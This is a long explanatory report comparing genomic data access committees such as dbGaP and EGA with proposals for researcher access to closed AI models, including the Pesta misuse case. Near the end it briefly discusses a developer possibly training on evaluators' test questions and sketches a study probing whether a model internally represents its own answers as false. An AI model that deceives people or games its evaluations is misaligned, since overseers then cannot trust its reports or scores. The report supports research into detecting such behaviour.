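# Genomic data access committees as a model for researcher access to closed AI models

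## How dbGaP and the European Genome-phenome Archive review requests

A data access committee reviews requests to use a restricted dataset and approves or refuses each one. Human genomics has relied on such committees for nearly two decades to decide which researchers may work with study participants' DNA and health records. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, now face a similar choice, because some outside researchers want to study those models in more depth than the public can. Who should decide which researchers get that access, and can genomics serve as a model for making the decision?

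A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Users of a closed model never receive the weights. They send requests through an interface, called an API, to a model that stays on the provider's computers. Much of the debate about researchers' access concerns options between sharing the weights and offering only an API, which the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane calls structured access. Genomic repositories have mostly taken a simpler approach, giving copies of their data only to people whom a committee has approved.

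### Why removing names is not enough

Plenty of genomic data are open to anyone. The Human Genome Project put its sequence into public databases with no limits on use, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) still runs open archives. But access to data about individual research participants is often restricted. In *Human Genomic Data* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office counted 28 repositories of individual-level human genomic data that NIH maintains or supports, 21 of which use controlled access, meaning that they release data only to named, approved users who accept conditions on how they use it.

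Researchers remove identifiers from these data before depositing them and give each participant a random code, and their institution keeps the key. But a genome is close to a unique identifier, and relatives share long stretches of it, so someone with a second sample or a genealogical database may be able to identify the person behind an anonymous record. By August 2014, when NIH announced its current Genomic Data Sharing Policy, researchers had already deduced participants' identities from anonymized data such as those of the 1000 Genomes Project, according to The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules*.

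The other main reason for controlling access is to honour participants' consent. The consent form people sign when they join a study may allow only certain research. Some participants agree only to research on one disease, while others agree to research in general but not to use by for-profit companies. NIH turns these terms into data use limitations, which are rules on what research a dataset may be used for. The limitations would still apply if re-identification were impossible, because a company that studied the DNA of people who had refused commercial use would break the agreement with them even if it never learned who they were. GAO also lists a third reason, that some data could expose stigmatizing traits or illegal behaviour, or be used to discriminate against a group.

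Participants' consent can widen access to genomic data as well as restrict it. Under NIH policy, a repository may share the data without access controls if participants explicitly agreed to that. A committee's authority therefore depends largely on consent forms that participants signed, often years earlier and for a different project.

### A request to dbGaP, step by step

The main US gateway is dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), part of NIH, has built it up from studies that NIH funds. Each study has a public page that describes its design and files, and NCBI extended its site redesign to these pages in September 2026. NCBI's *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026) suggests that researchers use the pages to judge whether the individual-level data would help before they request access.

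dbGaP sorts a study's participants into consent groups, each made up of people who agreed to the same uses of their data. The groups do not overlap, and committees approve access one group at a time rather than for the whole study. A researcher who wants data on every participant has to qualify for every group, and may well qualify for only some.

NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* limits applications to permanent employees at the level of a professor or senior researcher who oversee laboratory staff. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows may work with the data, but only under an eligible supervisor. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) also instructs repositories to reject any request sent from an email address without an institutional affiliation, such as a Gmail account. In practice, these conditions exclude independent researchers, however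 competent, because they have no institution to sign for them.

The data access request is short. Its main part is a research use statement of at most 2,000 characters, about the length of a journal abstract, which must cover the objectives, the study design, the analysis plan and how the research fits the data use limitations. The applicant also writes a summary for lay readers and names the collaborators and a senior IT official who can vouch for the institution's computer security. In its *Proposed Collection; 30-Day Comment Request* (2026), NIH estimates that the investigator spends 45 minutes on an application.

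The request then goes to the institution's signing official, an administrator who can legally bind the university or company. The official confirms that the applicant works there and meets the seniority rule, then co-signs, which makes the institution a party to the agreement alongside the scientist. Approval is tied to the institution, so an investigator who moves to another university has to close the project and apply again from the new one.

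The request reaches a data access committee only at this stage. Each dataset has an assigned committee, which compares the research use statement with the data use limitation. The committee can approve the request, reject it or send it back for revision, and a rejected applicant receives the reason and may resubmit. dbGaP still quotes an average of two weeks for this review, but that figure comes from a July 2017 entry in NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009), and the record of actual delays is less clear.

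The committee uses the study design and analysis plan in the research use statement to learn what the researcher will do with the data, not to conduct peer review. NIH lists the most common reasons for rejection: an inadequate letter from the ethics board, where the dataset requires one; a research use statement that conflicts with the data use limitation; and clerical errors about personnel, such as naming the applicant as the signing official. Weak methods and unoriginal questions are not on the list. Committees also have one concern beyond consent and paperwork, and may ask for more information when a project could harm or stigmatize a group or population.

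Suppose the participants in one consent group agreed only to diabetes research. A laboratory requests their data to look for genetic variants that raise the risk of kidney damage in people with type 2 diabetes. This purpose falls within the consent, so the committee can approve the request even if its members suspect that the sample is too small to find much. If a second laboratory, with a better record and a more careful design, wants the same data to study the genetics of schizophrenia, the committee has to refuse because the participants did not agree to that use. The laboratory may find another consent group whose members agreed to health research of any kind. A harder case would be a cancer research team that wants the diabetes patients only as a comparison sample. Their data would then serve cancer research, which the consent does not cover, and an applicant who described the project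 loosely might not notice the problem.

Approved investigators download the files in encrypted form and keep them on their own institution's systems or in a commercial cloud. They promise to use the data only for the research they described, not to try to identify anyone, and to report a security breach within 24 hours of finding it. After the download, NIH depends heavily on those promises because it cannot directly see what happens on a university's server.

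Unlike NIH's other repositories, All of Us requires researchers to analyse data inside its own cloud platform. The programme is collecting genomes and health records from more than a million people in the United States. GAO reports that the platform raises an alert when someone moves a large amount of data or when an unauthorized researcher connects from abroad, and that the programme audits compliance at random. Researchers may not publish findings that correspond to fewer than 20 participants. Access to All of Us is more like using an API than downloading a dataset. Most committees don't work this way, but they could ask for similar controls.

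Access to dbGaP data lasts at most 12 months. To keep the data longer, the investigator submits a renewal that reports progress, publications, any resulting intellectual property, and any violation of the terms and how it was remedied. The signing official and the committee then review the project again. An investigator who has finished the project instead files a close-out with the same kinds of report. They must also destroy all copies of the data, including those in the cloud, except what law, institutional policy or publication practice requires them to keep. The signing official confirms the destruction. If neither a renewal nor a close-out arrives within 42 days of the expiry date, dbGaP suspends the investigator's account, which blocks new requests and downloads.

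For every approved request, dbGaP publicly posts the research use statement and the investigator's name and institution on the study's page. NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026), a filing to the White House budget office, defends this practice as an ethical foundation of the agency's sharing policy because it lets participants find out who is using their data and for what.

### Who sits on the committees, and how much they handle

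NIH's committees consist of federal employees with relevant expertise. They work for the agency that funded much of the research, and normally have no stake in the applicant's project or the depositor's future papers. Under an old NIH charter, *Central DAC Charge and Roster*, one such committee chose one of its members as chair for a one-year term, needed four members for a quorum, and could bring in outside consultants when a request called for special knowledge. Policy staff screened requests before and after review, ran the voting system and corresponded with investigators, so members mainly read requests and voted.

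In 2021, an internal NIH working group found no unified framework for sharing and little communication among the committees and other bodies that oversaw the repositories, according to *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards*, a presentation from NIH's Office of Science Policy (Jacobs, 2026). The office later identified more than 40 repositories, not all of them genomic, that stored data long term and used an NIH body to approve requests. NIH now requires each repository to use a registered committee with a charter, a roster and a point of contact.

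The volume of work is large, but the figures for NIH differ. GAO reports about 47,200 requests to NIH's controlled-access repositories in fiscal year 2023, of which committees approved around 78%. In its February 2026 filing, NIH reports an average of 4,430 requests a year from 1,123 investigators. The two may count different things, since a single dbGaP project can include requests for many consent groups, so the difference is not good evidence that demand collapsed. The approval rate suggests that committees act more to check each request's fit than to choose among competing applicants, since approving one request does not reduce the data available to others.

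According to the same filing, running the system costs the federal government about $7.5 million a year for staff, hardware and software. That figure probably excludes the hours committee members spend on review, since the staff itemized are mostly software developers, content specialists and managers.

### The European archive leaves the decision with the depositor

The European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA) holds the same kind of material as dbGaP but divides the work differently. The archive stores the data, and a committee named by the depositor decides who receives them. According to the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which helps run the archive, the committee retains ownership of its datasets and control over every access decision, and EGA securely delivers the files to the people the committee has approved.

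Reviewing requests through their own committees appeals to depositors. A hospital or university that has made promises to its patients does not have to trust a distant agency to keep them, and its own staff know what the consent forms allow. The drawback is that committee members may hope to publish from the data themselves and may be competing with the applicant. Committees can also stop functioning as members leave. EGA has to remind members who leave their institution to name a replacement, which suggests that some committees consist of only one or two researchers.

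EGA can advise these committees but does not decide for them. EGA's *Best Practices* asks them to answer initial requests within two weeks and warns that if they don't, the archive and journals may follow up, and the dataset may eventually be withdrawn. A committee should confirm that the request concerns one of its own datasets and that the applicant has an institutional email address and still works at a real organization. It should also check sources such as PubMed or LinkedIn for evidence that the applicant is a genuine researcher. The applicant then signs a data access agreement that contains the terms of consent. If the committee refuses the request, EGA asks it to say so promptly and identify the terms the applicant has not met.

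As at dbGaP, EGA's advice to data access committees covers the applicant's standing and the permitted purpose, not the quality of the science. The advice is not binding, and EGA acknowledges that reviews can be inconsistent because no procedural standards apply across committees.

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international body that develops standards for sharing genomic data, has tried to make review more consistent. Its Data Use Ontology is a shared set of codes for permitted purposes and conditions. A depositor can label a dataset as open to research on one disease only, and a committee or computer program elsewhere will interpret the label the same way. EGA asks committees to use such a vocabulary where they can. GA4GH has also drawn up procedural standards for committees, but adoption is voluntary. EGA argues that common procedures would let committees recognize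 one another's decisions and delegate work, so a researcher who needs data from ten depositors would not have to persuade ten committees separately.

An AI company that reviews requests to study its own model is in roughly the same position as an EGA depositor. Both know the material better than any outsider could, and both have a stake in the decision.

### What NIH has changed since 2025

For most of dbGaP's history, reviewers decided requests mainly by what the researcher wanted to do with the data. NIH's recent rules put more weight on where the researcher works and how well their institution protects its computers.

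Since January 25, 2025, researchers who use controlled-access genomic data have had to attest that their institution's systems meet NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive government information on computers outside the government. The rule applied at first to 20 repositories and also covers researchers whom NIH does not fund, according to the University of Michigan's *NIH Issues Update on Genomic Data Sharing*. Some universities were not ready, and COGR, an association of research institutions, asked NIH for more time, according to its *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025). GAO found that NIH did not proactively audit security measures such as encryption, but looked into them case by case when it had reason to suspect an incident.

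The restriction by country is blunter and began earlier. In fiscal year 2023 about 7% of requests came from what the US government calls countries of concern (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela), nearly all of them from China, and committees approved these at about the same rate as requests from elsewhere. In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject new requests from those countries. Officials gave GAO several reasons, including doubts about the identity of a few applicants and the work of checking more than 2,500 such requests a year. In April 2025 NIH extended the measure to ban access by institutions located there. A diabetes researcher at a Chinese institution can no longer obtain the data, even if the project matches the participants' consent perfectly, and no committee can make an exception on the merits. Unlike a data use limitation, this rule comes from the state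 rather than the participants.

On September 24, 2025, NIH issued common standards for all its controlled-access repositories (NIH, 2025). They cover the access agreement, the review process, identity checks on users, security and public reporting on how researchers use the data. A repository that cannot comply may move its data to one that can, or suspend access until it complies. The original timetable ran to February 2026, but in April 2026 Jacobs presented later dates, with the transparency requirements due that fall.

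In December 2025, NIH proposed a broader Controlled-Access Data Policy that would cover all the human research it supports (NIH, 2025). The policy would by default require access controls for genomic data, individual health records, clinical trial data, images of the face and several other types of data. An institution could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly consented and a review had found the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. Comments closed on March 18, 2026, and NIH published them the following month in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). The policy appears to remain a draft.

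The draft also sets out what NIH considers the minimum for controlled access: someone reviews each request before release, the repository verifies the applicant's identity, users in countries of concern are excluded, and the data are protected under recognized security standards. A repository that only asks users to register or offers non-binding guidance does not qualify.

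## Delay, inconsistency and the misuse of NIH child brain data

*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few studies of data access committees from the inside. It reports an anonymous survey that 35 committee members answered between March and June 2022. The researchers recruited respondents through a GA4GH working group that three of the researchers led, and through an internet search for publicly funded genomic repositories. About a third of the respondents worked in North America and another third in Europe. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, some of whom probably already wanted to standardize review. Lawson also manages a software product that the survey asked about. Each respondent accounts for almost three percentage points, so the percentages are rough.

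Committees differ in how they decide. The full committee reviews each request in 37% of cases, a few members do in 52%, and a single member does in 11%. Of the committees, 41% require unanimity, another 41% require a majority vote, and 15% let the chair decide. A request that one member opposes could therefore fail at one committee and pass at another. Members also disagree about which uses the consent terms permit, and 29% of respondents named such disagreement within their own committee as a common cause of delay. More than a third rarely or never look at the original consent form. The survey did not test whether two committees would decide the same request differently, so it cannot show how often these differences in procedure lead to inconsistent decisions.

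Most members do committee work on top of their main job. It was not in the job descriptions of 71%, and only 6% spent most of their working time on it. Half said requests had increased over time, and almost none said they had fallen.

### How long researchers wait

Of the members surveyed, 36% said their committee usually finished a review in less than a week, and 58% said it took at least two weeks, including 27% who said it took at least a month. Lawson and colleagues infer that a researcher who needs data from four committees will probably wait a month or more. If each committee independently has a 27% chance of taking that long, the chance that at least one of the four does is 1 − 0.73⁴, or about 72%, which supports their inference.

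Applicants have reported much longer waits. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014), an early survey, included 80 people who had used dbGaP. Thirty of them said it had taken less than three months to complete their first application and receive the data, and another 30 said three to four months. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) described similar delays at Treehouse, a project at the University of California, Santa Cruz that compares a sick child's tumour with thousands of others to inform treatment. A straightforward application took the team two to three months on average, and a complicated one up to six. Once, the team waited a few months for permission to use an EGA dataset, then found that a labelling error had led it to the wrong kind of data and had to apply again.

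The Treehouse team also waited 12 months for data that St. Jude Children's Research Hospital had moved to its own cloud platform. The first estimate for running the team's analysis there exceeded $50,000, and the team had to negotiate a lower price. Keeping the data on the provider's computers gives the provider more control, but researchers may have to pay to use those computers.

Depositors' recent statements give shorter times, though these are not independent measurements. *Recurrent intra-tumour heterogeneity is a hallmark of metastatic prostate cancer* (2026) reports an average response time of 14 business days for requests for its EGA data. Review of requests for the EGA data used in *Loss-of-function variants in the CAPN1 activator CD99L2 cause X-linked spastic ataxia* (2026) can take up to eight weeks. The NIH committee responsible for the dbGaP data used in *Genetic variants in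 recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* (2026) typically responds within several weeks.

These figures can be reconciled because committee members count the time from when a request reaches them, while applicants also count any rounds of revision and the time their own university takes to review and sign the request. Santa Cruz's lawyers, for example, had to review the agreements. In the 2022 survey, 71% of members blamed delays on incomplete application forms, and 34% on verifying who the researcher was. Faster committees would probably remove only part of the wait.

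Data access committees may soon have more requests to review. FASEB (2026), a federation of US biological research societies, warned NIH that many independent repositories are unlikely to meet its proposed restrictions. Their data would then move to NIH's own repositories, and FASEB asked the agency to pay for more capacity to review requests.

### Matching requests by software

One proposed remedy is software that compares the request with the data use limitation. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to do this with GA4GH's shared codes for permitted uses. As Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, each dataset carries codes for the uses that participants allowed, and the researcher picks codes for the proposed project.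 The codes form a hierarchy in which health research is a subclass of general research, so a health project fits a dataset open to general research. The software would reject a request to use diabetes-only data for a schizophrenia project.

Cabili, Lawson and colleagues tested this on selected datasets from the Broad's own repository in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021). They could express 118 of 123 data use limitations and all 52 research proposals in the codes, and the software's decision matched the committee's in every case they tested. The result is good, but the sample was small, and it was favourable because the institute that built the software also supplied the datasets. The test also doesn't prove that the committee's decisions were right, only that the software matched them.

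dbGaP offers a broader test of the coding step, though not of the decisions. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, went through the limitations on about 3,600 consent groups by hand and found that 93% fitted the codes. Many of the rest concerned topics such as ageing or smoking, which are not diseases, or loose groups of disorders. The team planned to automate the least restrictive datasets first, where a wrong approval is least likely to break a promise to participants.

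Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 data access committee members for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators*. All 17 rejected full automation, but many liked the idea of software that flags missing documents or checks an applicant's identity. The request forms they shared ran from 3 to 18 pages, so even this limited automation would be simpler if committees first agreed on what to ask.

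Software of this kind can make review faster and more uniform, but it does not check whether the applicant's description of the project is accurate. A committee that sees only the form is largely unable to check this either.

### A false purpose passes review

In April 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked NIH for data from the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort, a study of about 9,500 children that includes brain scans, clinical tests and DNA. He said he wanted to study how men and women differ in brain size and cognitive ability, and NIH approved the request. According to court records described in the New York Times investigation *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026), that was not his real purpose. Pesta denies misleading NIH.

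In August 2019 Pesta and three co-authors published a paper on another subject, arguing that among people of mixed race, those with more European ancestry were more intelligent, and that genes were probably the reason. Geneticists criticized the paper for discounting other explanations. Its only measure of the families' social and economic position was the parents' education, so it could not account for income or employment. Pesta had also uploaded the children's genetic data to a foreign DNA laboratory, without NIH's approval, to predict their skin colour.

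The next month NIH ordered Pesta to stop all work with the Philadelphia data and began to investigate. About a year later, with the investigation still open, the agency approved his request for data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows more than 11,000 children. NIH did not answer when McIntire asked why. The reviewers may not have known about the stop order, or they may have had no rule that let them refuse an applicant who was only under investigation. The first explanation is plausible, because an NIH working group found in 2021 that the agency's committees communicated little. This approval is more worrying than the one in 2018 because NIH already had the relevant information by 2020, whereas the earlier committee would have had to detect a false statement.

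In 2021 NIH accused Pesta of misusing the Philadelphia data and barred him from its repositories for three years, its most severe penalty until then. Cleveland State dismissed him the following year. Pesta sued, claiming to be a victim of cancel culture, but a federal judge ruled that the university had fired him for his misconduct with the restricted data, not for his findings. An appeals court upheld the ruling in November 2025.

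The data stayed in use after the suspension because NIH could not recall a copy outside Pesta's control. Pesta told university investigators that he had destroyed the Philadelphia data, but could not say for certain whether John Fuerst, a graduate student who had analysed them with him on his home computer, had made a copy. Fuerst and his colleagues kept citing the ABCD data, and their 2024 book mentions the study about 200 times. Some of Fuerst's co-authors were not eligible for access either.

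Accounts differ on how many papers came from the misused data. McIntire reports that the group used data from thousands of children to produce at least 16 papers, and links the papers to ABCD. *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, a reply to the article by the ABCD Study's scientists, states that none of the 16 used ABCD data. It adds that Pesta has published nothing from those data, but that the associate he shared them with later published results in online journals. The Philadelphia study may explain part of the difference, since the Times article covers both datasets. Both accounts agree that NIH gave Pesta the ABCD data based on a misleading application, and that an unauthorized person then used them.

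Neither study's organizers told the families. ABCD's scientists say that no confidential information had leaked and that they did not want to draw attention to harmful claims. Parents and participants told the Times that they should have heard about it from the study. NIH publishes the purpose of each approved project, but that would not have helped much here, because NIH would have published the purpose Pesta had stated.

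Some critics object to NIH's policy of discouraging research that could stigmatize a group. Adam Candeub, now general counsel of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in a 2024 law review article that the policy obstructs the search for truth. Early in 2025 NIH removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from the description of stigmatizing research in its guidelines for one large genetic database. Someone who accepts Candeub's argument could still object to what Pesta did, because a committee cannot honour participants' consent, however broad, if applicants misstate their purpose.

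### What the incident counts leave out

Using government records, McIntire counted at least 63 occasions since 2007 on which researchers improperly received NIH data, used them for unapproved purposes or left them vulnerable to theft. NIH points out that it approved more than 92,000 requests over the same period, which works out to roughly one known incident for every 1,460 approvals.

This figure can't be treated as the rate of misuse, because the 63 incidents are only those that someone noticed and recorded. The two numbers may also cover different repositories. The incidents come from some of the 28 genomic repositories, but NIH doesn't specify which repositories its total includes. GAO's figures imply about 36,800 approvals in fiscal year 2023 alone, or 40% of what NIH reports for nearly two decades, so the two sets of figures must cover different repositories or use different units.

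GAO's April 2025 report covers a shorter period in more detail. NIH told GAO of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite an NIH database in a publication, which GAO did not regard as data management or security violations. Among the other 30, seven involved research outside the approved request and seven were security breaches, such as a compromised server. In three cases researchers broke the data use limitation, and in three others unapproved people gained access. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases, and often imposed none when researchers reported the problem themselves and fixed it quickly.

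NIH learned of these violations from researchers' own reports, from whistleblowers and from the renewal and close-out forms that committees review. Someone who wants to hide a misuse can leave it out of the form. Pesta published a paper that others could compare with his request, but a company that quietly used the data to develop a product might leave nothing for an outsider to find. NIH officials told GAO that comprehensive checks would be difficult because of the volume of research. GAO answered that NIH could make better use of its existing reviews, and warned that NIH might be missing violations.

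### NIH's reply and the new safeguards

NIH says it has since strengthened its controls. Researchers who want ABCD data must now complete training in responsible use and pass a test. According to the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, they must also work at an accredited institution, keep the data on highly secure computers and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. The last condition would exclude Pesta today, but it might not have in 2020, when NIH had not yet reached a finding against him, unless the agency also refuses applicants it is investigating.

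In 2024 a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university, according to a former NIH official and the study's co-director. NIH says it has made changes to prevent this from happening again. Its September 2025 standards require repositories to check identities and keep logs that NIH can audit.

GAO now lists its recommendation on monitoring as implemented on the basis of these standards, which should make it easier to catch impostors and suspicious downloads. But a repository's logs record only activity on the repository, so they would not have shown Pesta and Fuerst working on a computer at home. To detect such use, NIH would need to inspect researchers' own systems or keep the data on a platform it controls, as All of Us does.

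Stricter controls also put useful research at risk. The ABCD Study reports more than 1,800 peer-reviewed articles based on its data, on subjects such as early signs of depression and teenagers' use of social media. An older NIH overview listed more than 920 publications that reused dbGaP data, at a time when committees had approved about 20,000 requests. At Treehouse, 11,239 of the 11,485 tumour samples used for comparison came from public repositories, most of them under controlled access. The other 246 came from its partner hospitals, so the project would have lost most of its comparison samples if committees had refused its requests.

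## What Shevlane, Bucknall and Trager proposed for AI models

Once a researcher has downloaded genomic data, NIH cannot monitor or retrieve the copy. A developer that gives out a model's weights has the same problem, and anyone who has a copy can also use the model to perform tasks. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that developers should therefore let people use a model without giving them its weights.

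### A model is both information and a tool

A model's weights are information that people can inspect, copy and share. On a suitable computer, they are also a tool that can write an essay or sort social media posts by topic. Debates about publishing AI research had mostly concerned what information to release, such as the weights, the code or only a paper. Shevlane pointed out that a developer can keep the information private and let others use the tool in limited ways.

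Safe access to a model requires use controls, which determine who may use it and for what. A developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data or turn away applicants who plan to use the model that way. But use controls do little unless the developer also prevents people from modifying or reproducing the model. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer had trained it not to do, and can give a copy to someone the developer refused.

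Shevlane thinks releasing only the harmless parts works for facts, such as personal medical data or the number of warheads a country has, because the owner can share some and withhold others. It works badly for "how to" information, which serves good and bad uses alike. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users either couldn't run it or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot. Nobody can take information back once its harms become clear, and recipients can easily pass it on.

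Genomic data fit this contrast less neatly than the example of medical data suggests. A laboratory searching for variants linked to kidney disease needs individual participants' genomes, and the same files could also be used to study intelligence or skin colour. A repository can rarely reduce the files to a part that supports only the approved project, and it cannot recall them, as the Pesta case showed. Shevlane's argument for hosting a model therefore applies to much genomic data too.

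A developer that hosts a model can record every request, limit how many each user sends, close the account of anyone who breaks the rules and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had offered through an API since 2020. OpenAI allowed uses such as extracting keywords, banned spam and judged some other uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Shevlane also considered ways to protect copies of a model on users' own computers, such as encrypting the weights or making the model fail when someone alters them, but called this "an uphill struggle".

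### The objection that hosting centralises power

Developers who keep their models also decide who may study them, and may do so with sales in mind. Shevlane replies that a developer can host a model without making all the rules for it. Governments or independent bodies could set standards for access, and governments could require developers to let outsiders test a model's internals. Shevlane also suggests a central repository for hosted models, similar to GitHub, the site where programmers share code. An overseeing body would set the access rules for each model and monitor whether users followed them. The repository would also help academic laboratories and small companies that cannot afford to host their own models.

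The chapter also argues that open release may spread power less widely than its supporters expect. People who download a model can use it freely but cannot control how others use it. Those who already have power may benefit most. Making more handcuffs available, for example, would mainly help the police, because the law permits officers to use them. Similarly, an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss.

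This reply shows that hosting is compatible with outside control, but not that it will lead to it. A developer that holds the only copy can decline to join the repository, and unless a law requires it, has little reason to let others decide who gets access. The handcuffs analogy also fits researchers poorly, because a scientist who has the weights can test a company's safety claims without its permission, which shifts some power away from the developer.

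### What safety researchers needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked how much access researchers needed and distinguished five kinds. Sampling means sending prompts and reading the output, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. Fine-tuning means training the model further. Inspecting means examining the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Modifying means changing them, for example by switching off part of the model to see what happens. The fifth kind is access to background information, such as the training data and the model's architecture, and to related models for comparison.

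In April 2023, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety, starting with the publications of five AI organisations and adding papers that cited them. In 32 papers, the researchers studied a model that they or their employer had built. Another 22 used openly available models, six used only an API, and six combined these types of access. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, relied on an API alone, compared with five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' capabilities or safety.

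Bucknall and Trager checked APIs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2023 and found that none let users inspect or modify a model's internals. The work was therefore nearly impossible through them, which helps explain the zero. Closed models had not necessarily blocked 25 projects, though, because much interpretability research at the time used very small models, and several researchers said their methods were not ready for the largest ones. The sample also leaned towards companies that could study their own models.

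Their 12 interviews are better evidence that researchers were losing projects. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in academia, said access often decided what they worked on. One wanted to compare two fine-tuning methods, but OpenAI's API offered only one. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models they studied. The report cites an author who had explained a model's odd behaviour by the way OpenAI had trained it, then learned that OpenAI had not trained it that way. The interviews provide concrete examples of these problems, but 12 people are too few to show how common they were.

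Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" with output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions, related models and more background information. They left out access to inspect and modify model internals, which interpretability research depends on most, because that access was sensitive and the methods were immature. They also warned that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations could approximate its weights without much difficulty.

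Outsiders' access has deepened only slowly since then. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that even evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities can often only send prompts and see outputs, because companies restrict their access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes this level of access as typical.

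### A board to decide who gets more

Bucknall and Trager proposed tiers for access beyond the basics. Many researchers would get shallow access, and a smaller group that had earned more trust, perhaps by signing confidentiality agreements, would get deeper access. No researcher would get more access than their project required. A board independent of the company's own research could weigh the costs and benefits of each request. They do not say who would appoint the board's members or what rules it would apply, and they concede that someone would have to settle hard questions, including what counts as research.

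They also raised the possibility of a third-party organisation between developers and researchers, and compared it to the Foundation Models Review Board that Liang, Bommasani and colleagues had suggested in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022). Under that earlier proposal, a developer would announce which models were available and which research it considered most important. A researcher would submit a two- or three-page proposal covering the project's goals, the access it needed and how to manage the risks. At least three board members, including one from the developer, would judge the proposal's scientific merit, importance and ethics statement. The board would then make a recommendation, and the developer would decide.

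The developer could overrule the board, but not in secret. The board would therefore be much weaker than an NIH committee, which decides whether a researcher gets the data. The board would also judge the quality of the science, which genomic committees mostly do not assess.

None of these proposals names genomic data access committees as its model, and the committees do not appear in Shevlane's chapter or in Bucknall and Trager's report, including its appendices. Liang and colleagues drew on conference peer review and on ethics review of research proposals. Shevlane's chapter compares structured access to how laboratories that print DNA screen orders. The closest comparison to genomics is in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's blog post about the chapter, which likens remote analysis of a model to privacy-preserving analysis of health datasets, but that method does not determine who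 gets access. The comparison with genomic committees is therefore an inference, made because in both cases outsiders request a restricted resource and a small group judges each request.

### How the board differs from a genomic committee

A genomic committee mainly protects the people who gave their DNA. A board for a closed model would protect the developer's weights and trade secrets, and would also protect the public from the harm a stolen or altered model could do. These interests often coincide, which makes a refusal hard to interpret, because a company that sincerely cites public safety may also be protecting its business.

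Participants' consent limits what a genomic committee may approve. The nearest equivalent to participants for a model may be the people whose writing or conversations a company used to train it. But they did not sign consent forms limiting research on the finished model, so a board has no such limits to enforce.

The decision-makers' interests also differ. NIH's reviewers gain little by turning an applicant down, but *Controlled Access under Review* warns that data producers who help run committees, as depositors do at the EGA, may withhold data. An AI developer has more at stake than a geneticist who might lose some credit to a competing paper, because evidence that a model is unsafe could drive away customers or bring in regulators. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, suggest that companies may lack the incentive to manage access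 responsibly, especially where it conflicts with their duties to shareholders. A board independent of the company's research staff would not remove this conflict if the company appointed and paid its members.

dbGaP's users take away copies, though they may not pass them on. According to NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, the agency also treats a generative AI model trained on controlled-access data, including its weights, as a derivative of the data, since sharing the model could expose them. Someone who studies a hosted model takes away only outputs and measurements. If the developer later regrets the approval, it can end the access and still have the only copy of the weights.

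Hosting also improves the record of what researchers do, because the developer can log each prompt and each internal value that a researcher reads. The developer would then have a fair chance of noticing a project that drifted from its stated purpose. But researchers may have good reasons to object. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer that sees an evaluator's test questions could use them in training, after which a good score would mean little. They cite OpenAI's o3 model, which was tested only on the "semi-private" version of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI because the test's organisers kept the fully hidden version away from the company's API. They call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The problem is milder on a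 genomic platform such as All of Us, because NIH has no product whose test scores it could improve by looking at researchers' work.

### A request to study deception

Suppose a professor wants to know whether a closed model ever asserts something that it internally represents as false. The professor can't tell from the answers alone, because an honest mistake looks the same as a lie. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager in an interview that deception would be much easier to study with access to the internals "independent of what the model says". The professor plans to record the model's activations while it gives true and false answers, then train a probe, a small classifier, to tell the two apart.

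At dbGaP, a researcher would start with a study's public page. A closed model may have no public description of its internal structure, and the developer may replace the model during the research project. The developer could solve much of these problems by giving each version a permanent label and listing what researchers may inspect.

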